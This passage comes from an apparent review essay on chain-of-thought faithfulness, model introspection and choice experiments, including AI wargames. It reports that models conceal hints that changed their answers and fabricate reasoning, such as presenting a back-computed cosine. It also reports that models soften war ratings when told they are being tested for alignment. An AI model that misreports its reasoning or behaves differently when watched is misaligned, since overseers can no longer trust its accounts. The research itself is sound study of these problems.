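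| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor hint. A model may write that a professor favours option C, then argue for C as if it had reached that view on its own. The word search counts this as a mention, while a judge looking for dependence on the hint may not. Both are reasonable ways to score the text, but only the second tests whether the text describes the hint's actual role in the answer.

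With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size accounted for only about 7% of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues had found, so these rates are not fixed properties of a model. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge was more generous and that the model may have changed.

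Some switches may also have been unrelated to the hint, because an unsure model can change its answer after any change to the prompt. The sixth hint, which only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, gives a rough idea of how often this happens. It produced 186 switches in 5,976 runs, or about 3%. If the hint about an earlier conversation produced as many accidental switches, they would make up more than a quarter of its 650. A faithful account would not mention a hint that had no effect. Excluding 186 switches where the hint went unmentioned would raise the share of accounts that mention it from 35.5% to about 50%, so about half of the remaining accounts would still be incomplete.

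Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for telltale words, which appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the prompt told models to select exactly one answer, and a short reply has little room for explanation. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer has much weaker evidence than someone who can read the reasoning.

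### What an unmentioned hint leaves open

If a hint changed a model's answer and the written reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning is incomplete, but the rest of it may still be true. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) requires the prompt to affect the answer through the written reasoning. A hint can do this without being mentioned in the reasoning. For example, a professor's opinion may lead the model to write an argument for option C that it would not otherwise have written, and that argument may then lead it to choose C. The text shows the argument that led to the answer, but not why the model made it. If a hint instead changes the answer while the reasoning stays almost the same, the hint has bypassed the reasoning, which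 is then a poor guide to the process.

A hint test gives the same score whether a hint influences a model's reasoning gradually or at a single point. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes telling these cases apart by running the model again from different points in its own reasoning. The hinted answer should become a little more likely with each sentence if the influence is gradual, but its probability should jump if the hint acts at one point. Gradual influence could also make people's reasoning incomplete, since someone who has heard an expert's opinion may find the arguments for it more easily and never notice why.

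### Reasoning that does the work and reasoning that comes along

Written reasoning may be part of the computation that produces a model's answer, or it may accompany an answer that the model would have given anyway. People's written working varies in the same way. A shopper who adds up ten prices on paper needs to write them down to get the total, while someone who writes "7 × 8 = 56" in an exam to show their working could probably have answered without writing it.

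In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether models' answers depend on their written reasoning. They cut the reasoning off early, inserted mistakes, removed steps or reworded them, and checked whether the answer changed. Barez and colleagues give an example in which a model still answered that the square root of 144 is 12 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12". In Lanham and colleagues' tests, the reasoning mattered much more for some tasks than for others. It often seemed to matter less in larger models, which can presumably solve more problems without it.

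Later work fits this explanation. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a study in which the influence of written reasoning depended on how much computation a problem needed and how developers had trained the model, rather than on the model's size. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work showing that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. This makes sense because a model can use the text to store the intermediate results of a long calculation. The paper also cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

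Whether a model needs written reasoning to answer is separate from whether that reasoning mentions a hint. GPT-OSS-120B rarely needed written reasoning in Vankov and colleagues' experiment, yet in Young's tests its reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 85% of the cases where it switched its answer, one of the highest rates. The tasks differed, but written reasoning can evidently mention an influence on the answer even if the model could have answered without writing it.

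Tests of whether an answer depends on a reasoning step can be wrong in both directions. The answer may stay the same after a step is removed because the model can reach it another way, even if it normally uses that step, just as a person who has lost their notes may remember the figure. The answer may also change because the edited text looks unlike anything the model would write, rather than because the missing step was important. One method avoids editing the text by removing the information in a step from the model's weights and checking whether the answer changes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) instead inserts errors and measures how they affect what the model writes next.

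Even when a model needs its written reasoning, the text may not mean what it appears to mean. Jacob Pfau and colleagues found that models could solve some problems only when they produced filler, such as rows of dots, before answering, particularly after training designed for this. The dots gave the network more runs in which to compute but contained no information about the problem. Other researchers found that models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. Whether a model needs the text is therefore a separate question from whether it uses the text's content as a human reader would.

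Written reasoning can also be wrong when the answer is right, as de Varda noted. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues documented cases in which a model made an error in its reasoning and then continued as if it had not. For instance, when finding the perimeter of a triangle, a model might calculate the third side as 16 cm, then add the correct length, 13 cm, to the other two sides without correcting the earlier figure.

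### How a model added 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers compared a model's explanation with its internal activity. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a one-word answer to 36 + 59, and it answered 95. They then traced which internal features, or patterns of activity, had contributed to the answer.

The model added the two numbers by two routes at the same time. One estimated the sum from their approximate sizes and got about 92. The other worked out from their last digits, 6 and 9, that the sum must end in 5. Combining these results gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

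The explanation describes a valid method, but the researchers found that the model used a different one. They suggest that it learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training adjusted its connections until they gave correct sums, and it learned to explain addition by imitating its training text, where people describe carrying the 1.

In this example, the model wrote no steps before answering and explained its answer only afterwards, so the example is good evidence against trusting such explanations. Barez and colleagues treat it as a failure of written reasoning, but if the model had written out the carrying first, the text might have changed how it did the sum.

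The same researchers also found that the reasoning a model writes before its answer can describe one calculation accurately and another falsely. For one problem, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it was computing the square root of 0.64, and its internal activity matched that description. Another problem required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but the model couldn't calculate the cosine. When the prompt suggested that the final answer was 4, the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, and presented 0.8 as the cosine. Changing the suggested answer changed the supposed cosine to match, while in the square-root problem the model kept getting the right result.

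In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for internal concepts that were active both when a model reasoned in writing and when it answered directly. They then removed these shared concepts to see whether the answer became less probable. The amount of overlap between the two sets of concepts did not reliably predict how much removing the shared ones affected the answer.

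### People's explanations of their own choices

People also misreport the causes of what they do. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In their best-known demonstration, passers-by judged the quality of clothing laid out in a row and chose the rightmost article far more often than the others. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

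People can be unaware that they have changed their minds. In an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, students who believed they had a free choice wrote essays against their own views, and their opinions moved towards what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson proposed that people explain themselves by applying general theories about what causes what. A shopper cites quality because she believes that quality influences choices and position doesn't. Such reports are accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, but only because the theory happens to be right. This account closely fits the addition example, in which the model's explanation described carrying the 1, the standard theory of how someone adds.

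One group challenged this argument by reanalysing data from Nisbett and a colleague, and found evidence that people did have some access to their mental processes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the clothing experiment misidentify what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper may know that she judged one pair of stockings to be the best, even if she doesn't know that its position affected her judgement.

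Explanations of ordinary choices are also difficult to test, because nobody knows what a true one would look like. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, solved part of this problem by eliciting explanations that had to be wrong. They showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials they used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. In the original experiment, people noticed no more than 26% of the swaps, and only 13% at the moment they happened. The researchers call this failure to notice choice blindness.

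People who missed a swap usually gave reasons anyway. One praised the big eyes and shapely mouth of a face they had rejected. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between these reasons and reasons for real choices. In a second study, with 80 people, Johansson and colleagues used computer analysis to compare the wording of 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations of swapped ones, and found very few differences.

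The experiment shows that a fluent, specific and confident explanation can be false. It doesn't show that people's explanations of their real choices are false, since true and invented explanations may sound alike. It also doesn't show that people keep no trace of what they chose, and *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports evidence from pupil size and behaviour that people detect some swaps without reporting them. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* notes that researchers have replicated choice blindness beyond faces, with consumer preferences, moral decisions and reports of symptoms.

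Both people and models, then, can give unreliable self-reports. The shopper who cites quality and the model that argues for the professor's answer both leave out something that influenced them. A person's choice is still the product of human thought when their explanation of it is wrong, so a model's false explanation isn't evidence that it reasons unlike a person or that it doesn't reason. Self-reports from people and models may still differ greatly in reliability, but these studies can't measure that difference, because noticing a swapped photograph and mentioning a hint are different tasks and their percentages aren't comparable.

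Barez and colleagues still think it reasonable to hold models to a higher standard than people, partly because researchers can inspect and alter a model's internal activity in ways that would be impossible or unacceptable with a person. Researchers can therefore directly check a model's account of itself, as Anthropic's did with the sum.

### When models describe themselves correctly

Models have some accurate information about themselves. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that language models could predict whether they would answer a question correctly. This may not require introspection, because an outsider could also guess that an obscure question will be harder. Nisbett and Wilson had proposed a control for this in people, who should explain their own behaviour better than observers who know only the situation if they have inside knowledge. Researchers have since applied the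 same logic to models.

In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as whether they would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They also trained a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from records of it. The first model still predicted its own behaviour better than the second model could, and when the researchers changed its behaviour, its predictions changed too. They did not find this advantage on more complex tasks.

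Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald tested 21 open models on their knowledge of language in 2025 and found no such advantage. The probabilities a model gives to two sentences indicate which one it treats as more grammatical, and researchers can also ask it directly. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain their results. Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and asked them about their own future behaviour. Song and colleagues tested models without such training and asked grammar questions, which a model can answer well from general knowledge without using its own probabilities. Even the positive result reveals little about process. A diner can imagine the menu and predict that she will order the chocolate cake without knowing why she prefers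 it, and a model might predict its behaviour in a similar way.

In 2025, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues tested more directly whether models can report what causes their choices. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between options such as flats, using randomly generated weights for the features of each option. The models saw examples of choices but not the weights, yet they could later describe the weights with some accuracy, and training in self-description made these descriptions more accurate. However, the models might have inferred the weights by imagining a few choices and looking for a pattern, as an observer would.

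An experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic made that explanation less likely. He recorded the internal activity associated with a concept, added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. Nothing in the conversation hinted at the concept, so a correct report had to depend on the model's internal state. But it usually failed, and naming an added concept is much easier than explaining the steps of a calculation, which the model that added 36 and 59 described incorrectly.

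*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) cites a recent assessment by Ackerman that the best models have "limited, context-dependent" ability of this kind. The paper tests whether a model's stated reasoning correctly reports which of two conflicting sources of knowledge had more influence on its decision. This is harder than mentioning a hint the researchers added, because the model has to compare the strength of two influences. The study checks the reasoning against a statistical predictor of the model's decisions and does not examine the model's internal activity. Agreement would therefore show that the stated reasons follow the pattern of the model's choices, but an outside observer with enough examples could learn that pattern too.

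## Choice experiments, and why researchers analyse actions

Neither people nor models reliably explain their own choices, so many researchers analyse the choices rather than the explanations. In a choice experiment, they give people and models the same situation and list of options, then compare how often each group picks each option.

### A crisis in the Taiwan Strait

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a wargame, an exercise in which players make decisions in an imagined conflict. The players were 214 national security experts from universities, government, the armed forces and intelligence agencies, divided into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a crisis set in 2026, in which Chinese militia boats crowd an American aircraft carrier and its escorts near the Taiwan Strait.

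The game had two moves. In the first, teams recommended when the ships could open fire and whether to use a new AI defence system, which could either fire on its own or pick targets and leave the firing to a person. The researchers randomly varied how accurate the system was and how well the crew knew it. By the second move, the president had used the system regardless of the team's advice, and it had killed Chinese militia members by mistake. Teams chose a response from a list that ran from diplomacy to invasion. Some teams learned that China was moving to take control of the seas and airspace around Taiwan, while others learned that it was calling for calm. The two moves offered 21 possible actions in total, and teams could choose several at once. The designers intended none of the actions to be the best.

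GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game. All three are now old, so the results don't describe current models. In each game, a single model simulated a whole team by writing a discussion between six players and then stating the team's choices. For each model setting, ten simulated teams played each of the eight versions, for a total of 80 games.

GPT-3.5, the weakest of the three models, matched the human teams on the most actions. For 16 of the 21 actions, the difference between how often it and the human teams chose the action was not statistically significant, compared with 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, the experiment could miss fairly large differences, so these counts probably overstate the agreement.

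People's and models' choices also varied in similar ways across the different versions of the game. China's behaviour affected the choices of people and every model, while the accuracy of the AI system had no effect. The crew's training affected only GPT-3.5's choices.

### What the overall agreement hid

A count of matching actions gives firing on Chinese boats the same weight as gathering foreign intelligence. Lamparth and colleagues compared particular actions and found consistent differences between the models and the experts. All three models chose "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the experts did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also more often let the AI system pick targets while a person decided whether to fire. In the second move, all three models more often chose to increase defence production. GPT-3.5 also more often chose to call up civilian reserves, GPT-4 to do domestic intelligence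 work, and GPT-4o to carry out secret operations.

Of the three models, GPT-3.5 matched people on the most actions, but it also chose to fire on nearby Chinese vessels more often than either of the others, by 23 percentage points. A model could agree with experts on 20 actions and still start a war by differing only on this one.

The researchers also described every player on a team as a "strict pacifist" or, in other games, as an "aggressive sociopath". The descriptions would probably have mattered to people, but they made no significant difference to any model's choices.

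### How simulated discussion changed the choices

Lamparth and colleagues also varied the length of the discussion a model wrote before choosing, in steps of about 350 words, and included games with no discussion. They scored each team's aggressiveness as its aggressive actions minus its de-escalatory ones.

All three models made more aggressive choices after writing a discussion. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human teams, but GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than people as its discussions grew longer. Writing a discussion also led all three models to choose more actions in total, which took them further from the human average.

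The discussions were not very human-like. Almost every simulated player spoke once, and they rarely disagreed. The researchers call this "farcical harmony", and it persisted even when they told the models that the players had to discuss the options to reach agreement.

The researchers take the effect on choices as a sign that the models did not choose their actions first and then write a discussion to fit. The experiment shows that writing a discussion changed the choices, but not that the arguments were responsible, because any long passage about a military crisis might have had the same effect. A useful control would be to have the models write an equally long passage that weighed no options, such as a description of the ships.

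### The case for analysing actions

Choices are easier to compare than explanations. People and models choose from the same list, so nobody has to judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Researchers can count the choices and calculate how uncertain the counts are. Choices also determine what happens, since a ship that opens fire does the same damage whatever reasons the adviser gave.

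Researchers can analyse choices without assuming that anyone reports their reasons honestly or accurately, and without deciding whether a model has beliefs or wants anything. For example, they can check whether GPT-3.5 chose to fire more often than GPT-4 without knowing what, if anything, either model was trying to achieve.

For a language model, though, a choice is also a piece of text. It counts as an action because of what happens next, such as a program reading the chosen letter and moving a piece in a game. In the Taiwan game, a team's choices in the first move had no effect even within the game, because the second move was the same whatever the team chose. This was also true for the human experts, who knew that no real ship would fire.

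### Changing one condition at a time

If researchers change one thing about a situation and the choices change, they can conclude that the change caused the difference, even if they don't know why. Lamparth and colleagues compared choices made with and without the president's instructions, which told teams to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. With the instructions, GPT-3.5 chose to fire on Chinese vessels 17 percentage points more often, and GPT-4 chose two of the options for holding fire 24 points less often each. The models may have given most weight to the first priority. The experiment can't confirm that, but it does show that the instructions made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire, even though they included avoiding escalation.

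Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, instead changed the temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. They used a wargame by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in which one model plays eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each action has an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 reduced the average score of a small model called Mistral-7B from 6.37 to 3.33. Temperature doesn't alter the network's weights, so much of the original escalation came from the software picking less probable tokens, and the higher score does not show a settled preference for conflict.

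The prompt also had a large effect. Requiring the model to write about ways to de-escalate before it acted reduced the score to 2.76. The results each come from only ten simulations with one small model, but they show that claims about a model's aggressiveness must specify its settings and instructions.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, applied the method more thoroughly, to 20 models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model played a national leader and rated its willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenario stated five facts, each either low or high: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian casualties, military casualties and economic cost. Five facts with two levels each make 2⁵, or 32, versions, and every model rated each version ten times. The effect of civilian casualties, for instance, is

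(average rating of the 16 versions with high casualties) − (average rating of the 16 versions with low casualties)

Every combination of the other four facts appears once in each half, so their effects cancel out.

Maxim Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with one sentence added at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values". Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models gave lower ratings. The sentence also changed how much each fact mattered. The table gives the size of each effect in standard deviations because the ratings were closer together when the sentence was present.

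| Fact | Effect on willingness | Size without the sentence | Size with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High chance of success | Raises it | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| High domestic support | Raises it | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| High civilian casualties | Lowers it | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| High military casualties | Lowers it | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| High economic cost | Lowers it | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect in 17 of the 20 models. With it, that number fell to eight, and civilian casualties had the largest effect in the other 12. Civilian casualties moved up the ranking mainly because the chance of success lost influence. Their own effect rose from 0.81 to 0.88, but this increase was not significant, so the new ranking doesn't show greater concern for civilians.

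The added sentence caused these changes, but several motives or mechanisms could explain them. A model might take the sentence as a request to answer as a humane person would. It might have learned that text about alignment usually goes with peaceful answers. Or it might be trying to impress the tester. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the ratings alone can't reveal what a model wants. Chupilkin likewise says that the results don't establish deception and that behaviour can't reveal intentions. The experiment also doesn't show whether "tested", "alignment" or "human values" made the difference, because the added sentence contained all three.

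### Reading the rationales

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) makes the fullest case for studying what models write as well as what they choose. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed itself and its opponent in writing and predicted the opponent's next action. It then announced an intended action, called a signal, and chose its actual action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and each had a score from −95 to 1,000 that the models could not see. The models produced about 780,000 words of rationale.

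Kenneth Payne recorded signals separately from actions, so some findings don't depend on the models' rationales. GPT-5.2 acted within 50 points of its signal 75% of the time, Claude 72% and Gemini 50%. Claude matched its signals in 84% of its low-level actions, but 70% of its middle-level actions went further than it had signalled. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, and won six of the eight with one.

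The actions alone don't show why GPT-5.2 held back in the games it lost. It may have expected its opponents to hold back too, or it may have foreseen their attacks and accepted the losses. Across all its games, opponents' actions scored 43 points higher on average than its written predictions, so misjudgement probably contributed. Researchers can check such predictions against what the opponents did, so they can use them without trusting them as reports of the model's thinking.

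Payne makes a stronger claim for the rationales. After quoting two of them, Payne writes, "This is not anthropomorphism, but direct observation", and adds that the models write such assessments "unprompted as part of their decision process".

A researcher who reads a rationale sees only text, and research on faithfulness shows that the text may not have influenced the choice. The paper's appendix is more cautious, comparing the problem to research on human decisions, where "we cannot directly observe the causal chain from reasoning to choice".

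"Unprompted" is also misleading. The instructions required every model to assess how well it predicted its opponent, judged honesty and reasoned about its own reasoning, and then to rate the opponent on similar abilities. These are the topics Payne cites as signs of theory of mind and self-awareness, so the rationales are weak evidence that a model would think about its opponent's beliefs without being asked. The instructions didn't dictate what the models concluded, though, and some of the reasoning is quite specific, as when a model considers how to exploit an accident that its opponent has mistaken for a deliberate attack.

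Some of the apparent self-knowledge came from the briefing. On the first turn of one game, Gemini wrote that it projected "an image of unpredictable bravado" while calculating underneath. The briefing had described the leader it was playing as unpredictable, with a decision style of "intuitive with bravado". Claude, playing the same leader against a copy of itself, also mentioned its "unpredictable reputation" on its first turn. Neither model had yet done anything to earn a reputation, so both must have taken it from the briefing.

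Another quotation doesn't support the claim attached to it. Payne writes that Claude explicitly acknowledged its strategy of going further than it had signalled. In the quoted passage, Claude explains why it is going further than it predicts its opponent will, and doesn't mention its signal. The instructions required such an explanation whenever a model acted at or above the level it had predicted for its opponent.

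Payne's best argument is that the models wrote their assessments and predictions first, and the program gave these back to them before they chose, so the models couldn't have invented them afterwards to justify the choice. But the models might have chosen the same actions without writing any assessments or predictions. Researchers could test this by rerunning a turn with a different prediction inserted. Payne also points out that Claude made the most accurate predictions and won the most games. This fits the idea that its predictions guided its actions, but a more capable model might be better at both predicting and winning even if its predictions didn't guide its actions.

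The win rates are weaker evidence for an effect of deadlines than they appear, because the games with deadlines also used different stories. One of these stories told the models that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Researchers could separate the two by adding only a deadline to a story, just as Chupilkin added only one sentence.

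### Cooperative explanations and more severe choices

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), Solopova, Skorik and colleagues compared choices and explanations in four simulations that university instructors had designed for MBA students. Three were about international tensions in the Arctic, the Middle East and East Asia, and had two rounds each. The fourth was about an American wildfire and had one round. Each group of students represented a country or organisation. In each round, the group made an economic, a security and a political choice, each from three to six options. Six models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose from the same options and explained their choices.

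In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time. Gemini and Claude came closest. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Random guessing among three to six options would match the students 17% to 33% of the time, so the models hardly did better than chance in that round.

The researchers suggest that models update their strategies differently from people as a situation becomes more complex. A simpler possibility is that the models diverged because they lacked information that the students had. The students heard and discussed the results of the first round before starting the second, but the prompt required models to give their decisions for both rounds in a single answer. It also required one model to decide for every country, whereas each group of students had only one to think about.

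Both people and models tended to choose more severe actions in the second round, by the instructors' ratings. But the models' explanations were mostly cooperative in tone. About a third focused mainly on stability and de-escalation, and few argued openly for gaining an advantage over a rival. Someone who read only the explanations could easily underestimate how severe the choices became. The explanations may still be true, since governments also impose sanctions in the name of stability.

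It is hard to say whether these explanations were unlike people's, because the study did not analyse any from the students. Sorting explanations also takes judgement. GPT-4o did most of the sorting, and its definition of the stability theme covered both avoiding escalation and deterring an enemy, so the same label could apply to an argument for talks and an argument for a show of force.

### Predicting a belief and acting on it

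A model can correctly answer a question about someone's beliefs and still fail to use the answer. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested this with Sally-Anne stories in which the model had to make Sally mistaken about where the ball was, rather than read that she was. It could send characters in and out of rooms and move objects while they were away. For each task, the researchers also wrote a story in which the same events had already happened and asked the model who believed what. The table covers 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

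| Model | Answered all the questions correctly | Produced the required beliefs by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

All four models did about equally well on the questions, but GPT-5 did far better than the others at acting. A test of questions alone would have ranked it last.

The gap in the other three models may reflect difficulty with planning rather than a failure to apply what they knew about beliefs. Acting required a plan with several steps, and a step that achieved one goal could undo another. A person might likewise understand why Sally has a false belief and still struggle to plan the steps that would give her one. Forty people also did the acting tasks, using a mouse to drag characters, and did better than every model except GPT-5. They didn't answer the questions, though,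 so the study can't show whether people have a similar gap.

GPT-5's results are also odd because it succeeded at acting in 82% of the tasks where it had answered the questions correctly and in 73% of those where it had not. Its answers therefore did little to predict whether it would act successfully. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at tasks in that format, and they say that their results do not show how similar the process is to a person's.

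Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found a gap in simpler games that need no long plan. Two players each choose A or B in every round, and the opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model has to work out. Suppose choosing A pays 4 points if the opponent also plays A and nothing otherwise, while B pays 3 points if the opponent plays B and nothing otherwise. A player who thinks the opponent plays A 70% of the time should expect 2.8 points from A and 0.9 from B, and so should choose A. In general, the best action for someone with belief b is the action a that maximises

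Σ b(a′) u(a, a′)

where b(a′) is the believed probability that the opponent plays a′, u(a, a′) is the payoff, and the sum runs over the opponent's possible actions.

The researchers compared this best action with what three open models did. They measured the models' beliefs by asking the models and by estimating the beliefs from the networks' internal activity. In about 95% of games, acting on the beliefs estimated from internal activity would have earned more than the model's own play. The models also made poor use of the beliefs they stated. Llama 3.1's gain over choosing at random was only about a third of the possible gain.

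Part of the explanation is that the models tended to favour one letter over the other, which has little to do with strategy. They also had to reply with a single letter, which left no room for written reasoning. But when the researchers wrote the estimated belief into the prompt, the models' choices changed a lot without reliably improving their payoffs overall.

Other evidence counts against a general gap. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) found that when a model wrote out its reasoning in repeated games, a correct belief about the opponent went with better choices in most of the games. One opponent always cooperated, so the most profitable response was to exploit it. The model sometimes misidentified this opponent in early rounds and cooperated, then became more likely to exploit it after identifying it correctly. Against an opponent that copied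 the model's last move, the model was wrong about the opponent in almost half the rounds, but cooperated when it was right. Written reasoning may explain why this result differs from Sobotka and colleagues' result, though the games and models also differed.

A model can also earn more while predicting poorly, as Gemini 2.0 Flash did in the inspection game, where it predicted its opponent less accurately than chance. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, 2026) found that training on examples of play improved models' results in several games, but the models still had weaknesses in predicting opponents and tracking their beliefs. Models predicted better when the prompt described the opponent than when they had to infer its type from earlier rounds.

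### The limits of analysing actions alone

Counting actions avoids the problem of interpreting rationales, but researchers still have to decide what each action means. Lamparth and colleagues classed 12 of the 14 options in the second move as aggressive, including deterrence, foreign intelligence and information campaigns. A team that chose diplomacy and foreign intelligence would therefore score as more aggressive than one that chose diplomacy alone. Since the models chose more actions after writing a discussion, this classification may explain part of the rise in their aggressiveness scores. The researchers call the classification subjective and use it only to compare players.

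Numerical scores involve the same kind of judgement. In the game Elbaum and Panter used, 30 rounds of peace talks offset one nuclear attack in the score, and a different ratio could change which model looks more dangerous.

Even recording which action a player chose can be difficult. In Payne's games, a random accident sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 twice chose a lesser action but ended up in all-out nuclear war this way. The paper's main text explains this, but some of its footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war. One footnote contrasts this supposed choice with GPT-5.2's description of its attack as "controlled" and "limited". That description fits the action it actually chose, a set of tactical nuclear strikes, much better.

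Models may also behave differently outside the test. Chupilkin's experiment shows that one sentence about testing can change a model's behaviour, and a model might pick up the same information from less obvious clues. Human experts in a wargame may likewise take risks that they would avoid if lives were at stake. In both cases, choices made in a test are only indirect evidence of what would happen in a real crisis.

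Predicting what a model will do in a new situation often requires a hypothesis about how it reaches its answers. Chupilkin tested all 32 combinations of facts, so a researcher can predict a model's average rating for any of them from the data alone. But to predict its rating for a war with moderate casualties, or one fought for a different purpose, the researcher has to assume something about how the model combines the facts.

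One of the nuclear games shows how a prediction can fail without such a hypothesis. Near the game's deadline, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 had repeatedly done less than it threatened, and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 chose nuclear strikes. Gemini had extended a pattern from earlier turns to one where holding back would have meant losing. Someone who suspected that GPT-5.2 escalates when holding back means certain defeat would have made a better prediction.

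This hypothesis describes only what GPT-5.2's choices depend on, without referring to fear, ambition or any other mental state. Researchers could test it with more choice experiments, for instance by changing only the deadline. But nobody can run the experiment in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers would need some other kind of evidence to decide between hypotheses that fit all the earlier choices.

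## Measurements inside the model

Two hypotheses may fit all of a model's choices but predict different internal activity, which researchers can measure and alter if the model's weights are public. Such experiments can test whether a model that correctly predicts where Sally will look represents her belief separately from the ball's actual location.

### Reading activity and changing it

To build a probe, researchers record a network's activity on many texts and label each text with some property, such as whether a character's belief is true. They then train a small classifier to predict the label from the activity alone. For a vector of activity x, a typical probe calculates

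p = σ(w · x + b)

where training sets the weights w and the number b, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the probe also predicts the labels of new texts, the activity contains information about the property.

If a probe can read a property from a model's activity, that is weak evidence of the model's process, for two reasons that van Duijn and colleagues explain. A powerful probe may work out the property itself from other information in the activity. Even if the information is there, the model may not use it. Similarly, someone can tell whether a laptop is playing a video from the noise of its fan, but the laptop doesn't use that noise to play the video.

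A causal intervention tests whether the model uses the information. Researchers switch off part of the network, copy activity from one run into another, or push the activity in a direction that a probe has found. If the answer changes as the hypothesis predicts, that activity probably helps produce the answer.

A network trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello illustrates both methods. Kenneth Li and colleagues used probes to decode the position of the pieces, although the network's training data included neither the board nor the rules. When they edited the decoded position, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. Their probes were complex enough to have computed the position themselves, but Neel Nanda and colleagues later decoded it with simple linear probes. These probes worked only when the researchers labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours"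 instead of "black" and "white", so a model's categories may differ from those a researcher expects.

Interventions can also mislead. A large disturbance may change an answer regardless of the information the disturbance carries, so researchers compare it with a random disturbance of the same size. A lack of effect is hard to interpret too. Each layer of a language model contains many separate attention operations, called heads, and *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that researchers can remove most of them without a catastrophic loss of performance. A head may normally contribute to an answer even if removing it changes nothing, because other heads can compensate.

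### What Noor believes about the milk

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used both methods on Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. They followed each story with a statement, such as that the jug contains almond milk. They trained some probes to predict whether the statement was true, and others to predict whether the character would believe it.

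Many heads held information about whether the statement was true. The probes found no information about Noor's belief in most heads, but they predicted it with more than 80% accuracy from a group of heads in the middle layers.

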